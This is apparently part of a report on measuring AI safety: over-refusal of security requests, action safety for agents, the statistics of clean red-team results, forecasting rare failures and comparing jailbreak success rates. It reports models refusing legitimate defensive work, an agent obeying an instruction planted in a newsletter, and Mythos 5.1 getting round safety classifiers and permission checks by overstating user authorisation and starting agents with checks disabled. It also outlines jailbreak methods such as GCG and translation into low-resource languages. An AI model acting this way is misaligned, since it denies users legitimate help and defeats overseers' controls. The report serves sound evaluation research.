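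The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of requests without such words. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, the work of closing weak points before an attack. They refused no requests for help with analysing logs.

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by stating that the student was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often make false ones. A follow-up that varied only the statement also suggested that it increased refusals. However, the follow-up reused requests that the models had already refused, and some of these would probably have received an answer on a second try anyway. The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal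 rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, but the paper's other percentages imply that this group contained only about ten requests.

The method of detecting refusals is a larger weakness. A program searched the responses for set phrases, and three of the researchers checked its labels for 200 of them by hand. The program had labelled 50% of these responses as refusals, and the researchers 35%. They agreed with the program on 80%, so it wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed 5 real refusals. One of its phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. The 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may therefore be too high.

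Campbell and colleagues are not justified in concluding that their rates are upper bounds. The program flagged 12.2% of all responses but half of those in their sample, so the sample cannot be typical. If it was chosen to contain equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, the program's false positives and missed refusals would almost cancel. The true rate would be about 12.3%, but many of the refusals would be in responses the program had not flagged.

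Phrase matching can also miss refusals. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase search with a panel of three judge models on 150 responses. The two methods agreed on 97.3% of them, and in all four disagreements the phrase search had missed a hedged refusal.

A model that believed every claim of authorisation would be easy to deceive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos accepts unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, as part of a slight regression in alignment. Developers can settle permission outside the conversation, as Anthropic does by giving vetted people and organisations access to Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. Since Opus 5, Anthropic has also relaxed some restrictions for all users, who may now search source code for vulnerabilities. Defenders may therefore meet fewer refusals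 today than they did with the 2024 models.

### Agents that act

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to act for someone, can do harm without writing anything harmful. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong measure for such systems. In their account, a safe action has to meet three conditions:

- Competence: the action accomplishes what the user intended.
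- Restraint: the action uses no more authority than the user granted.
- Resistance: the agent does not obey a malicious request or an instruction that an attacker has planted in its material.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last month's newsletters from an inbox.

| What the agent does | Refusal? | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
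| Deletes the newsletters | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Deletes them and also empties the archive | No | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Deletes them and forwards the user's contacts, as one newsletter instructed | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A test that records only refusals would fail the first agent and pass the other three. Adding an over-refusal rate does not help, because the request is harmless and three of the agents carry it out. A score calculated without information about authority logically cannot detect the misuse of authority.

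Li and Zhao also make two testable claims. The first is that safety training can make a model less safe. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to reject planted instructions deleted accounts in 78% of one group of attacks, while the original model refused. The second is that training alone cannot make agents act safely, because the text a model reads does not contain the user's true intent or the limits of the authority the model was given. They conclude that a separate program should check each action against the user's permissions before the action takes effect.

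*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) provides a partial test. It reports 1,500 runs on 30 authorised security tasks in a closed environment, comparing four models with versions that third parties had altered to refuse less. The official Gemma 4 31B completed 1 of 150 runs, and the altered version completed 21 of 150. Neither version refused or took an unsafe action in any of these runs, so both had a refusal rate of zero despite a large difference in competence.

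That result supports separate scores, but it is weak evidence that safety training caused the difference. The altered Gemma was also better at ordinary coding, and the altered versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 completed fewer security tasks than the originals. David and Gervais recommend separate scores for refusals, unsafe actions, reliable tool use and the evidence behind an agent's findings.

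Li and Zhao's second claim is too strong. A user can write "delete only the newsletters", and a company can list an agent's permissions in its instructions, so the model is often told some of the limits. Li and Zhao themselves say it is an open problem how much authority a system can infer and how much someone must declare. Refusal is also still the right response when a user asks an agent to send the fake bank message.

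Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 illustrate why restraint needs its own measure. The model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models. But monitoring inside the company caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which it started other agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A restraint rate needs as exact a definition as a refusal rate, because different studies count different things. Li and Zhao cite a study in which agents used only the authority they needed in under 15% of requests, but that study counts any use of a broader tool than the task requires as excess authority, while Anthropic's figure covers attempts to get round a control.

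### What refusal rates do well

Refusal rates are easy to measure and repeat. RefusalBench needs only 705 responses per model, and a team can send the same requests to every new version. Its results were steady enough to make a large change between Claude versions stand out. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the outcome changed in 6 of 703 matched trials, with three new refusals and three requests no longer refused. Between 4.6 and 4.7, it changed in 113, and 112 of those were new refusals.

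The set-up has to stay the same, though. When Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions for 36 of the requests, the refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points.

Comparisons between versions can also show progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference that large is good evidence that the newer model resists those attacks better. But if OpenAI built these tests like its main jailbreak set, with prompts aimed at earlier GPT models, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts.

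Simple tests of single requests can also catch a loss of protection. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 found that the model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, a regression that over-refusal tests alone would have missed. The safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own chat site improved the results.

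## How much can a clean test result prove about rare harms?

A test result is clean if nobody observed a violation during the test. People can easily read too much into a clean result, because a model that causes harm only rarely will still pass most tests of ordinary size.

### The chance of a clean result

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of requests of a certain kind, and a team sends it *n* of them. The chance that the model passes any one request is 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, so that passing one request makes passing another neither more nor less likely, the chance of passing them all is:

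*Chance of a clean result = (1 − p)^n*

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If the true rate of harm is one in a thousand requests, the chance of a clean result is 0.999 to the power of 520, or 59%. Testers would probably see no harm from a model that would cause about a thousand harms in a million such requests.

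| True rate of harm | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | about 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Running the calculation backwards gives an upper bound on the rate. Set the chance of a clean result to 5% and solve for *p*:

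*Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 520 clean requests, the exact upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. At any higher rate, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no harms, so the team can state the bound with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.57% would still mean about 5,700 harms in a million similar requests.

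The 0.57% figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The probability that this model's rate is below 0.57% also depends on what was known about the model before the test, so it need not be 95%. The bound covers only harms the judge can recognise. If the judge misses half of all harms, the bound on actual harm roughly doubles, to 1.1%.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

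The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of a result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 favours the view that the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio gives the new odds.

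Suppose an unsafe model causes harm once in a thousand requests and an acceptable model causes harm once in two thousand. The chance of a clean result on 520 requests is 59.4% for the unsafe model and 77.1% for the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should lower that to 44% after a clean result.

Kaur works out how many requests a stronger conclusion would need. Let *p* be the unsafe model's rate of harm, and let the acceptable model's rate be a fraction *r* of it. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then:

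*Likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^n*

To bring the ratio down to a chosen target τ, take logarithms and solve for *n*:

*n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p × (1 − r)]*

With *p* at one in a thousand, *r* at 0.5 and a target of 0.1, the approximation gives 2.303 ÷ 0.0005, or about 4,605 requests. The exact figure is 4,602. Each tenfold fall in the rate of harm requires about ten times as many requests:

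| What a clean result would support | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards acceptable | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe model had less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

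The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough to support every claim in the first column but only the twofold shift in the second. For rarer harms, a developer with a clean result on such a set can report little more than an upper bound on their rate.

How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and on the starting odds that the model is unsafe. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. If the odds start even, the regulator should require evidence that shifts them a hundredfold toward the model being acceptable. If the odds of an unsafe model start at one to ten, a tenfold shift is enough.

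Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than assessing one model alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 1% to 0.5%, a team needs about 3,679 requests for each model. AdvBench's 520 requests can support a useful claim about one model, but running them on each of two models gives only a 22.6% chance of detecting that difference.

### The limit on feasible benchmarks

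Solving the same formula for *p* gives the lowest rate of harm at which a clean result can reach the target, if the team can afford at most *N* requests:

*Lowest rate ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N × (1 − r)]*

With 100,000 requests and a target of only a twofold shift, the limit is a harm rate of about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for rarer harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

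The limit depends on the number of test requests, so Kaur's word for this theorem, "impossibility", overstates how fixed it is. With a million requests, the limit is an unsafe rate of one in 720,000, and computing a million short answers is no longer very expensive. It is harder to find independent requests that resemble real attacks and judges reliable enough to grade the answers. Clean results also provide some evidence about rates just beyond the limit. For example, 100,000 clean requests lower the probability of a suspected unsafe rate of one in 100,000 from 50% to 38%.

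### One failure against a clean result

Kaur also compares a clean result with a test in which the model fails exactly once. The likelihood ratio for one failure is:

*(1 ÷ r) × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)*

For 520 requests, with the acceptable model again failing half as often, the ratios are:

| Unsafe model's rate of harm | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
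| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.995 |

When a harm is very rare, a clean test result provides almost no evidence that the model is safe. One failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, but it can't more than double them because an acceptable model also fails sometimes.

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about ln(1/r) ÷ [2n(1 − r)], which is one in 750 here. Kaur finds that a clean result is the stronger evidence above that rate. At one in 100, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale.

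That comparison is easy to misread. If an unsafe model fails one request in 100, it would fail about five times in 520 requests and an acceptable model between two and three times, so a single failure favours the acceptable model, as a clean result does. The unsafe rate must be between one in 750 and one in 375 for a single failure to be evidence that the model is unsafe and a clean result to be stronger evidence that it is acceptable.

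One confirmed violation still refutes a claim that a model never does something. Kaur treats whether a model never does something as a separate question, on which a clean result provides almost no evidence, however large the test.

### Prompts that resemble each other

These calculations treat 520 prompts as 520 separate pieces of evidence. Benchmark designers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians have a standard correction:

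*Effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]*

*m* is the average number of prompts in a cluster, and the correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts in each cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If a team wrote ten versions of each of 52 requests and the model always treated all ten alike, the team would have only 52 independent trials and an upper bound of 5.6%.

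The correction is approximate. For precise work, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the rate of harm to vary between clusters.

Several responses to the same prompt also form a cluster. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If each of the 4 prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response, which matters most to users, was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

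### Skilled attackers and positive controls

A fixed list of prompts is a weak way to distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones if both pass nearly every item. Kaur's general formula applies to any kind of test. Let q₁ be the chance that the test finds a violation if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it finds one if the model is acceptable. After *n* independent runs with no violation:

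*Likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n*

Kaur illustrates the formula with invented rates for a red-team campaign, meaning a complete attempt by a skilled attacker to break a model:

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Clean campaigns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
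| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

One clean first-row campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the earlier comparison between rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. Five clean fourth-row campaigns together provide slightly less evidence than that single campaign, even though the attackers in both rows are equally successful against unsafe models. If an attacker breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, the results provide no evidence about which models are unsafe.

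The unit of evidence is the whole campaign because an attacker adapts each message to the previous reply. A hundred such messages sent in an afternoon are one trial. Counting them as a hundred trials would raise the ratio to the hundredth power and make an afternoon's work look like near-certain proof. To get a second trial, the team has to start again with a different attacker or random seed and use nothing from the first attempt.

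Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the fault. A team testing for help with fraud could train a copy of its model to write fraudulent messages when asked in a certain way, and see how often red-teamers who don't know the trick find it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

A small number of control runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the red team finds the planted fault in 9 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 55% to nearly 100%. With a 10% success rate against acceptable models, the likelihood ratio for one clean campaign could be anywhere from 0.5, which is weak evidence, to less than 0.01.

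A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that recognises the test may hide a fault that the control shows. Either would make the test look more sensitive than it is. The other rate, q₀, is even harder to measure, because measuring it requires a model that the team already knows to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which is the cautious choice.

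### How much depends on the assumptions

In the main tables, Kaur assumes that an acceptable model causes half as much harm as an unsafe one. This assumption does not greatly understate the value of benchmarks. At an unsafe rate of one in a thousand, a tenfold shift needs 4,602 requests under this assumption. It would still need 2,302, the minimum, if the acceptable model caused no harm at all. Detecting a smaller difference between the models takes many more requests, about 23,000 for the same shift if the acceptable model causes only 10% less harm.

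The likelihood ratio compares only the two rates chosen for it. A clean result on 520 requests favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by nearly fourteen to one. But a model with the lower rate would have only a 7% chance of passing all 520, so the true rate is probably lower than both. The ratio also doesn't show that a rate of 0.5% is acceptable, and it would not be for a harm as serious as help with a biological weapon.

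Kaur takes the harm rates from sparse published estimates and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". A developer can avoid relying on them by deciding what rate would be intolerable and using that as *p*. The arithmetic still applies only to requests like those in the test, and Kaur found that two public benchmarks differed markedly from ordinary users' queries.

To make these assumptions visible, Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each category of harm. The entries include the unit of trial, the exact numbers of trials and violations, the correlation within clusters, the upper bound, the two success rates, the likelihood ratio and the strongest claim the test supports. If a harm is probably too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

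Most of these entries are easy to report, but in a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. The paper's claim that laboratories already have all the data is too optimistic, because q₀ is so hard to estimate. The reporting template also uses *m* for the number of responses per prompt, whereas the paper's discussion of clustering uses it for cluster size. A developer who followed the reporting template literally, with one response to each prompt, would report no loss from clustering even if all 520 prompts came from a single prompt template.

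### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli used the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to calculate how long a flight-control program would have to be tested. A common requirement was at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be about 114 years.

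AI developers can test faster than developers of aircraft software, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and don't need to wait for a flight to end. A rate of one harm in a million requests may also be tolerable for some uses, and three million independent clean requests would be enough to support that bound. But Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it, and the same is true of a long plan or a piece of code written by a model.

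Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, any two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal a single joint failure. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

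Developers who combine a model with a separate classifier need to test the two together, because clean results from separate tests can't rule out that both fail on the same requests. If each lets through one harmful request in a thousand, multiplying the rates gives one in a million, but this assumes the failures are independent. If the same unusual wording defeats both, the true rate could be much closer to one in a thousand.

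Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for a time *t₀* without failing:

*Chance of lasting a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

If nothing is known beforehand about a program's reliability, a program that has run without failure has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failure. Applied to 520 clean requests, the same formula gives a 50% chance that the next 520 will be clean, but only a 0.05% chance that the next million will be. The second figure depends heavily on the assumption of complete ignorance, and a developer with good reasons to trust the model could justify a higher one.

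Most of the confidence then has to come from those reasons. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone needs a program to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. That person must already be almost that confident before testing begins. They found that a good record from earlier projects would help only modestly. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

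One practical response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidance that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, which led designers to add separate protection. An AI developer can similarly limit what a model can do, so that a rare failure causes less damage.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

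A clean result records only that each answer passed, but a model may have come much closer to failing on some prompts than on others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures among many more prompts than they test. They estimate the chance that the model produces a harmful output for each prompt, then look at how the highest of these chances grows as the number of prompts increases.

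An invented example shows the pattern. Write each chance as a power of ten, so that one in 10,000 has an exponent of −4. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst one by the same factor, here 0.75:

| Number of prompts | Exponent for the worst prompt | Chance of harm from that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
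| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |

Jones and colleagues convert each chance *p* to a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods.

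When researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 counts as accurate if the truth is one in 100. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

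Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer, because that takes little computation. The test prompts and simulated deployment prompts also came from the same generator. The experiments therefore tested the method on a larger number of prompts but not on new kinds of prompt, and Jones and colleagues say that they did not study such changes. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test.

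Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. They used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested.

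A rare kind of prompt can cause this error. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, however carefully it is fitted. Schwarzer and Niekum designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, though they did not design the toxic prompts.

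They propose training the model until its failures follow the line. In the experiment with optimised attacks, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

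### Making rare failures common enough to count

Researchers can look for rare failures directly instead of extrapolating. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the likeliest word at each step. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

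With that many samples, even a very good judge could distort the result. If it randomly misjudged one in every 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. Errors of that size probably do not explain the Llama result, because the same judge found harm for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo 3 7B. The judge's rate of random false alarms on that model cannot have been much above one in 50,000.

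To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

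Estimated rates of harmful answers can change greatly with the wording of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for one of 25 ordinary paraphrases it was 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to the rate for another.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model behaves in a rare way, using only its answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, generates variations on them and repeats. If one in ten prompts passes the first threshold, and one in ten variations passes each of three higher thresholds, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The paper applies the method to GPT-5.4 and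 Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations, to estimate how often they produce excessively long answers.

Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, which they build from another model's vocabulary. This lets them compare models under identical conditions, but real users do not write such prompts. The researchers therefore say that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

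## What does a count of red-team violations show?

A count of red-team violations means little unless readers also know how much effort went into finding them. Suppose red-teamers make 100 attempts to get fraudulent messages from one model and find three violations, and make 10,000 attempts on a second model and find 30. The second model has ten times as many violations, but its attack success rate is 0.3%, a tenth of the first model's 3%.

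The rates have 95% intervals of about 0.6% to 8.5% and 0.2% to 0.4%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But if fraud experts made the 100 attempts and a program worked through a fixed list to make the 10,000, the gap may be due more to the attackers than to the models. Kaur points out that a harm rate always depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the sampling and the assumptions about who is attacking, as well as the model.

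### What has to match

Before comparing two counts, a reader should check six things:

- **The rule broken.** One team may count any deceptive text, and another only messages that ask for a password.
- **The attacker's skill and access.** An expert who can see how close each attempt came to succeeding will find more than a beginner with a chat window.
- **The budget.** This is the number of attempts, hours or dollars allowed for each goal.
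- **The stopping rule.** Attackers may stop at the first violation or carry on collecting them.
- **The judge.** Two judges can label the same response differently.
- **The safeguards.** The team may attack the model alone or the whole product.

Red-teamers' access can greatly affect how many violations they find. Anthropic gave red-teamers from the US and UK governments direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks, so their count would not be comparable with one from the public. Safeguards also vary between contests run by the same company. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's public contests use models with their safeguards on, while its private contests for developers sometimes use models without them.

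The stopping rule is easy to overlook. A team that stops at its first violation will report a count of one, however weak the model is. Its rate is misleading too. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, and many teams each stop at their first violation and divide one by their number of attempts, their rates will average:

*−p × ln p ÷ (1 − p) = 6.1%*

That is more than four times the true rate, because a team that happens to succeed on its second attempt reports 50%. Teams can avoid the problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance, which Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend, or by adding up the violations and attempts from all campaigns before dividing.

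### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

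Many published attack success rates fail the condition of coherence because they measure the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that worked. A goal is one harmful request, and some papers count it as achieved if any of several hundred attempts worked. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with the rates that Huang and colleagues published for two jailbreaks, generation exploitation and GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words, while GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

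| | Generation exploitation | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Published attack success rate | 89% | 31% |
| Final responses sampled per request | 392 | 1 |
| What counts as success | The judge accepts the most promising of the 392 | The judge accepts the only one |

Huang and colleagues concluded that generation exploitation was more effective. But a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392). The two rates measure different things, so they don't show which attack is better. GCG ran 500 rounds of search before producing its one response, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would sample responses from 392 of those rounds.

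They also tested repetition without any jailbreak by sending 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers very random. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who presents a new jailbreak should show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request 50 times.

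Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one asking how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such a list partly reflects the model's willingness to answer ordinary questions.

### The judge can reverse a ranking

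Measurement validity also depends on the judge, and an equally accurate judge is not enough. Suppose two models each give harmful responses to half of all attacks, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Safe responses the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

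Model B appears less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method.

Real differences between judges can be far larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, according to a judge that looked only for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, according to a judge model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model, they found that 31 were just translations of the request back into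 English. The phrase search had counted these as successes because they contained no refusal. The researchers had no independent labels for the full set of responses, so the stricter judge's error rate is unknown.

Changing the budget reversed another ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that uses a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, while the story attack could generate only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to at most five responses, the story attack led by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

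Few published rates would fully meet both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions, but a comparison that falls somewhat short can still be informative. In Gray Swan's November contest, GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest rate, 0.3%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 11.4%. Gray Swan tests models anonymously in its contests, so participants could not try less hard against a model they favoured. False alarms could explain the gap only if the judge had flagged about one in nine of Nemotron's safe responses and almost none of Terra's. The order of those two models is therefore credible, but a gap of one percentage point would need much closer checking.

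### From one attempt to fifty

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of jailbreak attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, and reports each model's chance of a break within one attempt. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra it is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
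| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |

Only the first column contains measurements. The other columns show how quickly a small rate can grow, but real attempts are not independent, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

The chance of a break over repeated attempts could be lower than the average success rate suggests, because some attacks work much better than others. Suppose a tenth of the attacks each have a 14% chance of success and the rest never work. The average is 1.4%, but someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it 50 times has only a 10% chance of a break. If 1.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating an attack 50 times is no better than trying it once.

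Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of such differences in an experiment with 100 harmful requests. Across most settings, about 20% of single responses were harmful. Making the model's answers more random hardly changed that average, but it gave many more requests a small chance of getting a harmful response, so the share that got at least one in 49 tries rose. Two models with the same rate of harmful responses on a single attempt can therefore have very different rates over 50 attempts.

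Attackers can also succeed more often than the figure for independent attempts suggests, because they usually learn from a refusal and try a different attack. Safeguards around the model can lower their chances. OpenAI treats accounts that it assesses as higher risk more conservatively, so a fiftieth attempt from the same account may face stricter controls than the first. When the attempts are messages in one conversation, earlier messages can also change how the model answers later ones. The reliable way to estimate the chance of a break in 50 attempts is to run many campaigns of 50 attempts and count how many succeed.

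### Attackers who adapt

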